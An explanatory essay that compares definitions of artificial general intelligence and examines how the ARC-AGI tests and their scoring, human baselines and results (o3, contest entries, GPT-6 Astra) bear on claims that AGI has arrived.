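| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The zeros for memory storage come from tasks such as recalling a grocery list from an earlier conversation. Rereading a very long transcript can partly hide this weakness, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this fails for work that builds up over days or weeks.

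In this definition, the ARC-AGI tests fall under on-the-spot reasoning. Even if a perfect ARC-AGI score guaranteed full marks for that whole domain, it would have raised GPT-5's total only from 57 to 60. Of the five definitions, this one gives the clearest measure of how far an abstract reasoning test falls short of showing general intelligence.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the total can mislead. A system with 90 points and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) therefore compares several ways of averaging the domains, some of which let strong scores make up less for weak ones. With a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, GPT-5 would get zero because at least one of its scores is zero.

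The equal weights and the list of domains are also choices. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the definition leaves out six of the theory's 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch and bodily movement. A robot could therefore score 100 without being able to pick up a cup.

### Five verdicts on one model

GPT-6 Astra also had strong results outside ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI reported 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and described the model as leading in computer use and professional work. The table applies each definition to these facts.

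| Definition | What the results show | Is Astra AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Skill-acquisition efficiency, at human level for any skill | It learns one family of games at least as efficiently as most people | Not shown for other skills |
| Universal intelligence | It earns high rewards in a few hand-made environments | No verdict, as there is no pass mark |
| Most economically valuable work | It does well on selected professional tasks | Not shown for most work |
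| Levels of performance and breadth | It is far more capable than the general systems of 2024 | Yes, at the Emerging level or higher |
| Ten abilities of a well-educated adult | It is very strong in reasoning and mathematics | Not shown for all ten domains |

Two people can agree about everything Astra can do, yet one can answer "yes" based on Google DeepMind's levels and the other "not shown" based on the ten domains. The same verdicts would apply to the Google and Anthropic models that, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, had passed 97% on ARC-AGI-3 by mid-November.

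Astra may remember new information much better than GPT-5 did, but a puzzle score cannot establish that. In August 2026, the project page from Hendrycks and colleagues still listed totals only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, not Astra. The charter's standard is also not a fair test of general intelligence in the everyday sense, because no individual person outperforms other people at most kinds of work.

Greg Brockman based his case for Astra on office tasks as well as the games. According to Information Age, he stressed at the launch that the model could work through spreadsheets, fill in forms and navigate websites, often at superhuman speed. People do this work for pay, so the tasks bear more directly on the charter's definition than ARC-AGI-3 does. But they are only part of office work, which is itself only part of the economy.

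### Whether AGI is too vague to test

Johnson does not believe Astra is AGI, because she sees no definition or measurement stable enough to support that judgement. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, doubts there will ever be a single test, since the "general" in AGI covers so much. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects definitions that range from flexible, reliable intelligence to outdoing the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive to differences in definition.

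One reply is that the word is vague, but each precise definition can be tested. GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100 on the ten domains, so it was not AGI by that definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about the systems of 2025. It also notes that the definition does not specify whether a system passes if it needs a person to prompt it at every step.

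This reply is mostly right, but a precise definition is not necessarily testable. Legg and Hutter's formula is the most exact of the five definitions, but nobody can compute it. The charter's definition is loose, but it would become testable if OpenAI fixed a list of jobs, a way of weighting them and a group of workers for comparison before seeing the results. A company that waited until afterwards to decide whether to weight jobs by hours or wages could pick whichever produced the answer it wanted, and Walsh points out that OpenAI has a financial reason to want a particular answer.

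Another response is to stop asking whether a system is AGI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that there is "no clear finish line" for AGI and recommends basing policy on three specific abilities instead: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. Hendrycks wrote it with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang seven months before his own definition of AGI appeared.

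*A Definition of AGI* also separates the last of these abilities from AGI. It uses the term "Recursive AI" for a system that can carry out all of AI research and development without human input, and so produce markedly better successors. Hendrycks and colleagues note that such a system could arrive before or after AGI. It might be a superb AI researcher but lose points for auditory processing because it cannot follow a tune. A system with all 100 points, meanwhile, might be no better at AI research than most well-educated adults.

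## How the ARC-AGI tests measure abstract reasoning

The ARC-AGI tests are a practical substitute for Chollet's formula, which nobody can calculate for a real system. ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025) consist of grid puzzles. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of games and has its own scoring rule, so a score of 50% on it means something different from 50% on the other two.

### The grid puzzles

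Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) write in *ARC-AGI-2* that the puzzles usually give two to five examples and need only "core knowledge", which they regard as innate in people. This includes the ideas that objects persist and that some things pursue goals, as well as simple counting and basic geometry such as symmetry. A task may require counting the holes in a shape, but never reading a word or knowing a historical fact. If tasks required such knowledge, a language model trained on enormous amounts of text would start far ahead of most people, and its score would reveal little about how well it learns.

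ARC-AGI-1 had 800 public tasks and 100 private ones, which the organisers used to score competition entries. In 2024 they added 100 "semi-private" tasks for testing commercial models. Those models run on their developers' computers, so testers have to send the tasks there, which creates a small risk of a leak.

Scores can also leak information about hidden tasks. Over four competitions, entrants received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. An entrant could change a program, resubmit it and learn a little about the tasks from whether the score rose.

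Many ARC-AGI-1 tasks also needed less reasoning than the designers had hoped. The best entry in the 2020 competition solved 20% of the private tasks, but all the entries combined solved 49%. Most of the successful entries used brute-force search, trying huge numbers of possible programs until one reproduced the examples.

ARC-AGI-2 makes the tasks harder by combining several ideas in one. In one puzzle, coloured rectangles with holes work as a key, and each of the other shapes takes the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes. The solver has to realise that the rectangles are a key before using them.

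Chollet and colleagues tested candidate tasks on 407 people and kept a task only if at least two people solved all or part of it within two attempts. They also divided the tasks so that average human accuracy on the public, semi-private and private sets differed by no more than one percentage point, which makes scores on the three sets easier to compare.

People's success on the ARC-AGI tasks had no clear relationship with their occupation, programming skill or mathematical background. Chollet and colleagues take this as a sign that the tasks measure general problem-solving. The result suggests that people don't need specialist training to solve the tasks, but the same pattern might appear if the tasks measured patience.

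### The games in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 has no worked examples. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and knows which controls are available: some or all of five keys, an undo button and clicking on a cell. Nothing explains what the controls do or how to win. The game waits for each move, so quick reflexes do not help.

Here is an invented game of this kind. The screen shows a red dot, a yellow ring, a dark square and some grey and yellow walls. The player presses a key, and the dot slides left until it hits a wall. A few presses later, the dot passes through the ring and turns yellow, and after that the yellow walls no longer stop it. The dark square is behind a yellow wall, so reaching it might be the way to win. The player works out a route through the ring to the square, and the level ends when the dot gets there. The next level adds a blue ring and blue walls, so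 the player has to visit the rings in the right order.

*ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities that the games are meant to test, and the invented game needs all of them:

- **Exploration:** pressing keys to find out what they do.
- **Modelling:** working out that the ring changes the dot's colour and that the colour decides which walls stop it.
- **Goal-setting:** guessing, without instructions, that the dark square is the target.
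- **Planning and execution:** choosing a route and changing it if something unexpected happens.

The grid puzzles mostly test modelling, because the examples supply the information and the solver knows what to produce. ARC-AGI-3 also tests the other three abilities but gives one overall score, so a low score does not show which of them a system lacks.

The designers wanted every game to differ from existing video games and from the rest of the collection. Two games were probably too similar if one program could play both and was at most half as long as two separate programs combined. The designers also aimed for levels that random play would win no more than once in 10,000 tries, though they accepted that someone might win an easy opening level by luck.

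ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 of the 110 hidden games, which are semi-private. It reserves the other 55, which are fully private, for its competition. The 25 public games are easier and serve mainly to show the format. The hidden games use mostly different mechanics, so practice on the public ones should be less useful.

### The scoring formula

A game can show how much experience a player needed as well as whether the player succeeded. ARC-AGI-3 therefore counts every action that affects the game, including those spent exploring, but does not count thinking, however long it takes. According to *Tycho* (2026), which describes an AI system built to play the games, restarting a level counts as one action, and the actions from the failed attempt still count.

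ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* sets out the calculation:

1. Each completed level scores (human baseline actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15. An unfinished level scores 0.
2. The game score is a weighted average of the level scores. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 has a weight of 2, and so on. The game score cannot exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight.
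3. The final score is the average of all the game scores.

Suppose the human baseline is 10 actions for each level of a five-level game. An AI agent finishes the first four levels in 20 actions each and never finishes the fifth.

| Level | Weight | AI actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
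| 4 | 4 | 20 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 5 | Unfinished | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | | | 2.50 |

The game score is 2.5 ÷ 15, or about 17%, even though the agent finished 80% of the levels. The agent's slow pace lowered the score more than the unfinished level did. It would have scored 67% if it had finished the same four levels in 10 actions each, but only 25% if it had finished all five in 20 actions each.

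*ARC-AGI-3* explains that without squaring, an agent that needed twice as many actions as people would get half marks, which the designers considered too generous for inefficient play. The weights make the opening levels count less because they are tutorials.

The gap between levels finished and points scored is often smaller than in this example. An agent in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) cleared 143 of the 183 public levels, or 78%, and scored 59.4%. It usually needed fewer actions than the baseline on the levels it cleared. Much of the score it lost came from levels it didn't finish, which are always the last in a game and so count the most.

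The maximum score for a level in ARC-AGI-3 is 115%, as the paper's text states. The paper's printed formula is wrong because it applies the limit before squaring, which would allow 1.15², or about 132%. ARC Prize's scoring rules set the maximum at 115%, and *OPINE-World* (2026) gives the same limit for the code behind the official scorecards. *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scorer, also gives 115%. The formula also assumes five levels per game, but the paper's design rules require at least six. In a six-level game, the level weights run from 1 to 6 and add up to 21.

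An agent reaches the maximum score by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, and using even fewer does not raise the score. Two systems in *Tycho* scored 100% on the public games, although one used 14.5% fewer actions than the other.

### Scores below 1% at launch

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) compared people with the most advanced, or "frontier", AI models: "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." A model could finish some levels of the games slowly and still score that low.

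Under the current rules, ARC Prize stops a model on a level once it has used five times the baseline number of actions. A model that finishes a level right at that limit scores (1/5)², or 4%, for that level. If it did this on the first two levels of a six-level game and then got stuck, it would have finished a third of the levels but scored 0.57% for the game (0.04 × 3 ÷ 21).

The models still did very badly. A model that finished every level at the slowest permitted pace would have scored 4%, so those that scored 0.5% or less must have left most levels unfinished. They also cannot have matched people throughout any of the 55 semi-private games, because doing so in just one would have earned them 1.8%.

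Published versions of the launch scores differ. The table compares the figures that *Workspace Optimization* (2026) took from ARC Prize with those in a revised version of the ARC-AGI-3 paper.

| Model | Quoted in *Workspace Optimization* | Revised version of *ARC-AGI-3* |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0% | 0.10% |

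Gemini is ahead in one column and Opus in the other. ARC Prize loosened its scoring in April 2026, which may explain the increases but not the fall in GPT-5.4's score. The differences are tiny. Over 55 games, the gap between 0.25% and 0.50% equals about 14% of the score for one game.

The online commenter momom2 objects that the formula is informative mainly for systems close to human performance. The launch scores support this, since they barely distinguish a model that finished a few levels slowly from one that finished none. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* uses 160 game replays and reasoning records to examine how the two models played, because their scores of 0.43% and 0.18% could not show that.

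### The human baseline

ARC Prize recruited members of the public in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions and paid them about $130 each, plus $5 for every game they solved. The testers had never seen the games before and had one attempt at each. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that ten people tested each game. A game qualified if at least two of them finished it, and the designers revised or dropped the rest.

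ARC Prize sets the baseline for a level at the "upper median" number of actions among the people who completed it. This is the middle count or, if an even number of people completed the level, the higher of the two middle counts. ARC Prize leaves out people who got stuck, so the baseline for a hard level comes from the few who completed it. In one public game, bp35, only two of 14 players reached the end, so the baseline for the last level is the higher of their two action counts.

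At launch the baseline was the second-best player on each level. ARC Prize changed it to the median in April and raised the maximum level score from 1.0 to 1.15. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that luck had too much influence under the old rule. On at least one level, an early choice made without enough information could make it impossible to finish in the fewest actions.

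Because of the squaring, the baseline has a large effect on the score. An agent that needs 30 actions scores 11% against a baseline of 10 and 25% against a baseline of 15. ARC Prize also revised 15 of the public games on the same day, and *Workspace Optimization* calculated that their total baseline rose by 11%, from 9,215 to 10,253 actions. Scores from before and after that day are therefore not directly comparable.

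### What "humans solve 100%" means

The 100% figure means only that at least two people finished each game, not that a typical person can finish every game on the first attempt. Participants attempted about nine games per session, so no one finished all 135 in one.

ARC Prize published the results of 342 attempts at the public games. Players solved the whole game in 145 of them (42%). All ten players who tried r11l solved it, but only two of the 12 who tried sp80 did.

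If ARC Prize scored its testers the way it scores models, their average would be well below 100%. For example, ten people played ft09, which has six levels. Four of them finished it, and the others completed three, two, two, one, zero and zero levels. Even if all ten had played with perfect efficiency, their average score would have been at most 46%.

Human scores on the earlier tests also need careful reading. Two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks scored 97% and 98%. *H-ARC* (LeGris and Vong, 2024) tested 1,729 people on the public tasks and found averages of 76% on the training set and 64% on the evaluation set. For ARC-AGI-2, the forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* notes that "100%" refers to tasks that at least two people solved, sometimes only in part. It reports no known case of a person scoring 100% on the 120 semi-private tasks.

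| Test | Best-known human figure | What that figure means | A more typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 97–98% | Scores of two individuals | 64% average on public evaluation tasks |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 100% | Two or more people solved at least part of every task | 66% of attempted test grids solved |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 100% | Two or more people finished every game | 42% of attempts at public games ended in a full solution |

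The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* warned at launch that human and AI scores were not on the same scale. momom2 calls the contrast between 100% for humans and less than 1% for AI "basically p-hacking" (choosing an analysis because it gives the desired result). momom2 used ARC Prize's graphs and help from Claude to estimate that the average person would score between 40% and 80%.

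Recordings of people playing suggest that the lower part of this range is realistic for the public games. *Tycho* ranks AI systems against 340 human first attempts by levels completed and then by number of actions. A system that scored 43.9% ranked near the middle.

Chollet replied to similar complaints online, when the second-best player still set the baseline. He said that many of the testers were unemployed or underemployed, whereas many AI benchmarks compare models with people who have PhDs. He also said that at least five of the ten testers finished most of the games, and that even the best human runs used far more actions than an ideal first attempt would.

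The public data broadly support him, since 16 of the 25 public games have five or more full solutions. Some people may also have failed because they gave up. Unsuccessful attempts lasted a median of 5.9 minutes, compared with 8.1 minutes for successful ones. The designers had allowed for about 20 minutes.

Chollet's reply shows that the testers were not an elite group, but it does not justify comparing 100% with 0.26%. The first number is the share of games that at least two people could finish, while the second measures how efficiently a model played. The charge of "p-hacking" is too strong, because ARC Prize set out to build games that people could solve and so had good reason to remove the ones they couldn't. Its later change to the baseline also made the test slightly easier for AI.

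### What counts as beating ARC-AGI-3

*ARC-AGI-3* defines beating the test as matching or exceeding human-level action efficiency, averaged across all the private games, when the system sees each game for the first time. "Human-level" means the median among people who completed each level, which is a higher standard than the performance of a randomly chosen person.

Ordinary people have general intelligence, yet most of their recorded attempts at the public games ended without a full solution. This weakens Chollet's argument that any true AGI would eventually pass because ordinary people can. A system could fail to pass on its first attempt and still learn as well as many people do. The argument is more convincing for a system that gets several attempts at each game, as the panel of testers did as a whole.

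ARC Prize also writes that a score of 100% means an AI was at least as efficient as the median on every level. Its formula is slightly more lenient, because very efficient play on some levels can make up for a slow one. In a five-level game, an agent that gets the maximum of 1.15 on each of the first four levels needs only 0.70 on the last to reach 100%, so it can take about 19% more actions than the baseline there.

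The definition covers all 110 hidden games, but ARC Prize's published scores for commercial models, including Astra's 99.9% in September, cover only the 55 semi-private ones. ARC Prize concluded that Astra had surpassed human parity by the test's measure of action efficiency. This is reasonable if the two hidden sets are about equally difficult.

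## What was claimed when ARC-AGI tests were solved

AI systems have scored above 85% on each of the three ARC-AGI tests. OpenAI's o3 did so on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, and four contest entries on ARC-AGI-2 in results that ARC Prize released in December 2026. ARC Prize published forecasts before these results came in, so readers can compare its view of what the tests show with what happened.

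### o3 on ARC-AGI-1

Language models made almost no progress on ARC-AGI-1 for four years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Then ARC Prize tested o3, a "reasoning model" that writes out a long series of steps before it answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives these results for the 100 semi-private tasks:

| Setting | Attempts per task | Score | Estimated cost per task |
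|---|---|---|---|
| Less computing | 6 | 75.7% | $26 |
| More computing | 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |

Chollet, who wrote the post, called the result "a genuine breakthrough". In his account, older language models store millions of small programs and fetch the one that fits the prompt, so they fail when a task is unlike anything they have stored. He thought o3 could build a new program from pieces it already had, by trying many chains of steps and keeping those that looked promising. He admitted that this was speculation, so the post's claim that o3's improvement "proves that architecture is everything" looks too strong. OpenAI had also trained o3 on 75% of the public training tasks, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training.

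Chollet did not think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy tasks and he expected it to score lower on a harder test in the same format. Even with 1,024 attempts per task, o3 missed about 9% of the 400 public tasks, and ARC Prize described the ones it missed as straightforward for people.

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute objected instead that solving the tasks "by brute-force compute defeats the original purpose", according to Kowatek's *OpenAI's o3 model aced a test of AI reasoning*. Chollet's post denies that brute force explains the result, and o3 needed only six attempts per task to score 75.7%. But each attempt used about 56,000 tokens (words or parts of words), roughly the length of a short novel, on puzzles that people solve without writing anything down. Mitchell's objection therefore has some force even for the lower-compute setting.

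ARC Prize's post also reported that a large combination of contest programs, using little computing power, could by then score 81% on the private tasks. This counts more heavily against reading the 87.5% score as a sign of AGI, because the programs were made for solving grid puzzles and nobody would call them generally intelligent. If narrow systems can reach 81%, a score of 87.5% should raise anyone's estimate of general intelligence only slightly.

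Most of Chollet's forecasts held up. He expected that o3 might score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2 even with a lot of computing power. A year later the best verified commercial model scored only 37.6%, so he was very probably right. He also expected costs to fall quickly. Within about a year, the price of a leading result on ARC-AGI-1 fell from about $4,500 a task to $12, largely because newer models ran fewer attempts in parallel. That was still more than the roughly $5 a task that ARC Prize had paid people.

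His forecast that a smart person would score over 95% on ARC-AGI-2 without training has less support. ARC Prize's testers solved 66% of the test grids they attempted, although ARC Prize had not chosen them for being smart.

### ARC-AGI-2, from 24% to 91%

ARC Prize runs its yearly contest on Kaggle, a website for programming competitions. Entries must run offline on limited hardware, which excludes the large commercial models. The 2025 contest drew 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams, and the best scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2's private tasks at $0.20 per task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

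Commercial systems scored higher. ARC Prize (2025) reported 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 54% for a system from the company Poetiq. Poetiq's system put Google's Gemini 3 Pro in a refinement loop, which repeatedly proposes a solution, checks it against the examples and revises it. Gemini scored 31% without Poetiq's loop.

Mike Knoop, who founded ARC Prize with Chollet, asked in the same post whether this was AGI and answered "Not yet". He thought engineering was now the main obstacle to higher accuracy on the grid puzzles, while matching human efficiency still needed new scientific ideas. He also suspected that models had been trained on so much ARC-like material that even the hidden tasks were no longer fully new to them. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* concluded that newer methods were "simply overpowering" the test.

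Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen's entry scored 91.25% in the 2026 contest and that three other teams also passed 85%. Chen won the first ARC-AGI grand prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* had promised the prize to the top entry, whether or not it reached the 85% target, because this was the test's last year in the contest.

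Knoop's expectation about engineering seems to have been right. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. Several copies of an open language model write and test programs for each puzzle in separate workspaces, and another step inspects their solutions and revises the answers. Much of the work went into compressing the model, which has 176 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), so that it could run on four modest graphics cards. Frieder attributes the score to many such choices rather than any single one.

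Better models probably helped too, but beating the previous year's winning score did not require a very large one. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard.

These entries count against the view that a high score on the grid puzzles is enough to show general intelligence. Chen's system scored 91.25% on a harder test than the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, on which o3 scored 87.5%, and it used far less computing power. If a high score were enough, an offline contest entry would have as good a claim to be AGI as o3 did. More plausibly, people have learned how to build systems that solve this kind of puzzle.

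### ARC-AGI-3, from under 1% to 100%

In February 2026, Chollet wrote in a post quoted on Hacker News that he expected AI systems to saturate ARC-AGI-3 in "about one year". He added that scores would "go up fast" if the big laboratories targeted the test directly, as they had targeted ARC-AGI-2. When the test launched in March, he told people to watch its leaderboard for an AGI breakthrough.

The best verified score rose slowly at first, from 0.51% in March to 7.78% in July, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Then, just over five months after the launch, Astra scored 62.7% with the same standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between moves.

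ARC Prize called this "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities", almost the same phrase Chollet had used for o3, and again declined to call the model AGI. According to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), Chollet said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and brought forward his forecast for AGI.

Chollet's revised forecast is consistent with his denial that Astra is AGI, because a result can make AGI seem closer without proving that it is here. How far the forecast should move depends on whether OpenAI trained Astra heavily on similar games, because Chollet predicted in February that such training would produce a fast rise. The early date is weak evidence of faster progress in general if OpenAI did this, and much stronger evidence if it did not.

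Pixel Magazine compared two indexes that each combine results from several benchmarks, and they differed on how large an advance Astra was. The research group Epoch AI's index ranked Astra clearly first. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 61 points, the same as OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score with the standard harness was eight times Sol's. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 on that index.

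By December, an updated model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had become the first to score 100% with the more favourable harness. But Faisal reports that the $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed. The winner of that year's ARC-AGI-3 contest, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. Contest entries play the fully private games offline, so the lower score doesn't show that these games are harder. No system has yet beaten the test as ARC Prize defines it, because that definition includes the fully private games.

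### "Welcome to the AGI era"

Brockman's statements about Astra varied in strength. Information Age quotes him as calling it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" and predicting that people would one day date the creation of AGI to about this time. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he left it to the reader to decide whether AGI had arrived but added, "I think we're there". On the day of the launch, Brockman posted online that ARC-AGI-3 was saturated.

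The education writer Stefan Bauschard reads the line about an "era" as a historical claim rather than a measurement. The first smartphone began the smartphone era even though it lacked many features of today's phones. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) calls Astra "proto-AGI" because the public evidence does not show that it has human-level intelligence across the full range of real life, or that it outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

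This is a fair reading of "Welcome to the AGI era", but not of "I think we're there", which is a claim about the present. A historical claim also eventually needs a standard. People agree on when smartphones arrived because they roughly agree on what a smartphone is.

OpenAI had not settled on such a standard. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently dismissed AGI on a podcast as an "irrelevant marketing term", Information Age reported. He and Brockman could both be right, since a vague term can still apply to clear cases. But if Altman is right, Brockman's claim cannot be checked until Brockman says what he means by AGI.

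OpenAI's charter is the obvious source for a definition of AGI, and it bases that definition on economically valuable work. GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, matches this definition much more closely than any puzzle does. Yet OpenAI reported no GDPval result for Astra, according to EconoTimes (October 2026).

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, went further than Brockman and wrote on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI, so Huang had a commercial interest in the claim.

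*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), published on launch day, called the model impressive and probably a genuine advance. Marcus had argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and he felt vindicated because Astra wrote down the rules of the games in a compact notation of its own. His main question was how robust this ability is. He suspected that Astra would do best where a computer can check the answer and would have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. These predictions could be proven wrong, so they are more useful than a bare denial that Astra is AGI.

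Toby Walsh told Information Age he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He also said ARC-AGI-3 tests fluid intelligence (reasoning about unfamiliar problems) and efficient adaptation, which are only part of human intelligence. Rebecca Johnson objected more generally: "A high benchmark score can establish strong performance on that benchmark." Both are right that the score alone is not enough to show general intelligence, but Brockman also based his case on Astra's skill at using a computer.

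Forrester accuses the sceptics of moving the goalposts. Marcus helped write the ten-domain definition of AGI that Hendrycks and colleagues published, but then turned to ten requirements from a bet, several of which Forrester considers closer to superintelligence. Demanding superintelligence from a system before calling it AGI would be unfair. But Marcus can dispute Huang's claim without the harder list, because nobody had published a total score for Astra under the ten-domain definition either.

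### Closing one gap and closing all of them

ARC Prize says its tests measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI. To find this gap, its designers look for tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI systems. Its slogan is that there is no AGI while such a gap remains.

Astra closed the gap between AI and people on one family of games, but that does not mean it produced AGI. A single kind of task that people can learn and AI cannot is enough to show that AI has not matched people at everything. To show that it has, someone would have to rule out every such task.

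Chollet wrote in 2024 that people will know AGI has arrived once it is "simply impossible" to invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This standard covers all possible tasks, so solving a single test can't show that AI has met it.

The slogan also depends on ARC Prize's definition of AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can. One missing skill disqualifies a system under that definition, but may not under Google DeepMind's levels, which require only a wide range of tasks. If Walsh's eight-year-old beats Astra at something trivial, ARC Prize would have to say that Astra is not AGI, while someone using the levels could disregard the loss.

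How the designers choose tasks also affects what a launch score means. Suppose they try 1,000 kinds of task and find that people easily beat AI systems on only three. They build a test from those three, and AI systems score close to zero. They would have seen the same score if people had won on 600 of the 1,000. A launch score near zero, such as the 0.26% that ARC Prize advertised in March, therefore shows that a gap exists between AI and human intelligence, but not how large it is.

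"Simply impossible" is hard to establish, because designers who can't find a suitable task might only have run out of ideas. They could make the standard more practical by recording how much work each search takes. For example, several independent teams could have a month and a fixed budget to find tasks that most people can solve but the newest model can't. If the teams kept failing, that would be good evidence that little of the gap is left, especially if they had succeeded easily against earlier models.

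The lifetimes of the tests are already rough evidence of this kind. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years before o3, while ARC-AGI-3 lasted about five months before Astra. A shrinking gap would shorten these lifetimes, but greater effort could too. All four leading US laboratories were reporting ARC-AGI scores by 2025, and Faisal counts 8,466 teams across the two 2026 contests, nearly six times as many as in 2025.

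### ARC-AGI-4 and the moving target

In March 2026 a user of the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions* predicted that Chollet would respond to success on the new test by saying companies had gamed it and then releasing ARC-AGI-4. The user feared this could go on for 25 years. Another user, firestar464, replied that the whole idea was to keep making new benchmarks until one measured reasoning properly.

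The first user was right that ARC-AGI-4 would come. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to launch it in the first quarter of 2027. But ARC Prize celebrated Astra's result, and neither it nor Chollet dismissed the result as gaming. Chollet changed his forecast because of it, which someone determined to explain away every success would not do.

Other evidence also suggests that the series follows a plan. Chollet wrote in December 2024 that work on ARC-AGI-2 had begun in 2022, well before o3, and that ARC Prize had already started on a third test in a new format. A year later, ARC Prize described its method as improving the tests in response to AI progress until the gap between people and AI reaches zero, so the tests are supposed to change. The complaint about a moving target would be justified if ARC Prize changed its definition of AGI whenever a system came close to meeting it.

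The complaint has some merit on one point. ARC Prize had earlier said that matching human learning efficiency would mark the arrival of AGI. In December 2025, Knoop wrote that ARC-AGI-3 would compare the action efficiency of people and AI, which he equated with learning efficiency. Astra then matched people's action efficiency, but ARC Prize did not declare that AGI had arrived. Someone who took both statements literally could reasonably feel that the standard had moved.

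ARC Prize warned at the launch of ARC-AGI-3, when every model was scoring below 1%, that saturating the test would not prove AGI. So it did not invent this restriction to avoid calling Astra AGI. The earlier statements were at fault for making the test sound more decisive than it could be.

ARC-AGI-4 will be a harder case. It will focus on tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones, which the organisers call the "invention gap". In December 2025, Knoop still considered machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" to be science fiction. Within a year, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers.

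Faisal reports that ARC Prize's team took that proof as a sign that AI can work exhaustively through open problems once people have formalised them. On this view, proving someone else's conjecture differs from having the idea that leads to a new one. The distinction is reasonable but not sharp, because a difficult proof may require new ideas. Unless ARC Prize specifies before systems attempt the test how to recognise an invention, critics can say that it reclassified each success as mere problem-solving after the fact.

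It also matters whether ordinary people can do the tasks. People often invent small things, such as a makeshift tool or a rule that makes a children's game fairer. A test of inventions like these, which most people could manage in a few minutes, would fit the original purpose of the series. But if ARC-AGI-4 requires ideas that few people ever have, a low score will no longer show that AI lacks an ability most people have, and Chollet's standard for recognising AGI will not apply to the test.

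## Whether a high score shows abstract reasoning

A system can get a high score on an ARC-AGI test without reasoning abstractly. It can pick up an accidental pattern in the puzzles, train on huge numbers of similar ones, or use a method that works only on coloured grids. The argument over o3 and Astra was mostly about what their scores meant for AGI, and the people in it largely assumed that a high score came from abstract reasoning.

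### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI benchmarks existed. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) traces formal work on construct validity to tests for things that nobody can check directly, such as personality. For example, there is no true reading of anxiety to compare with the score from an anxiety questionnaire.

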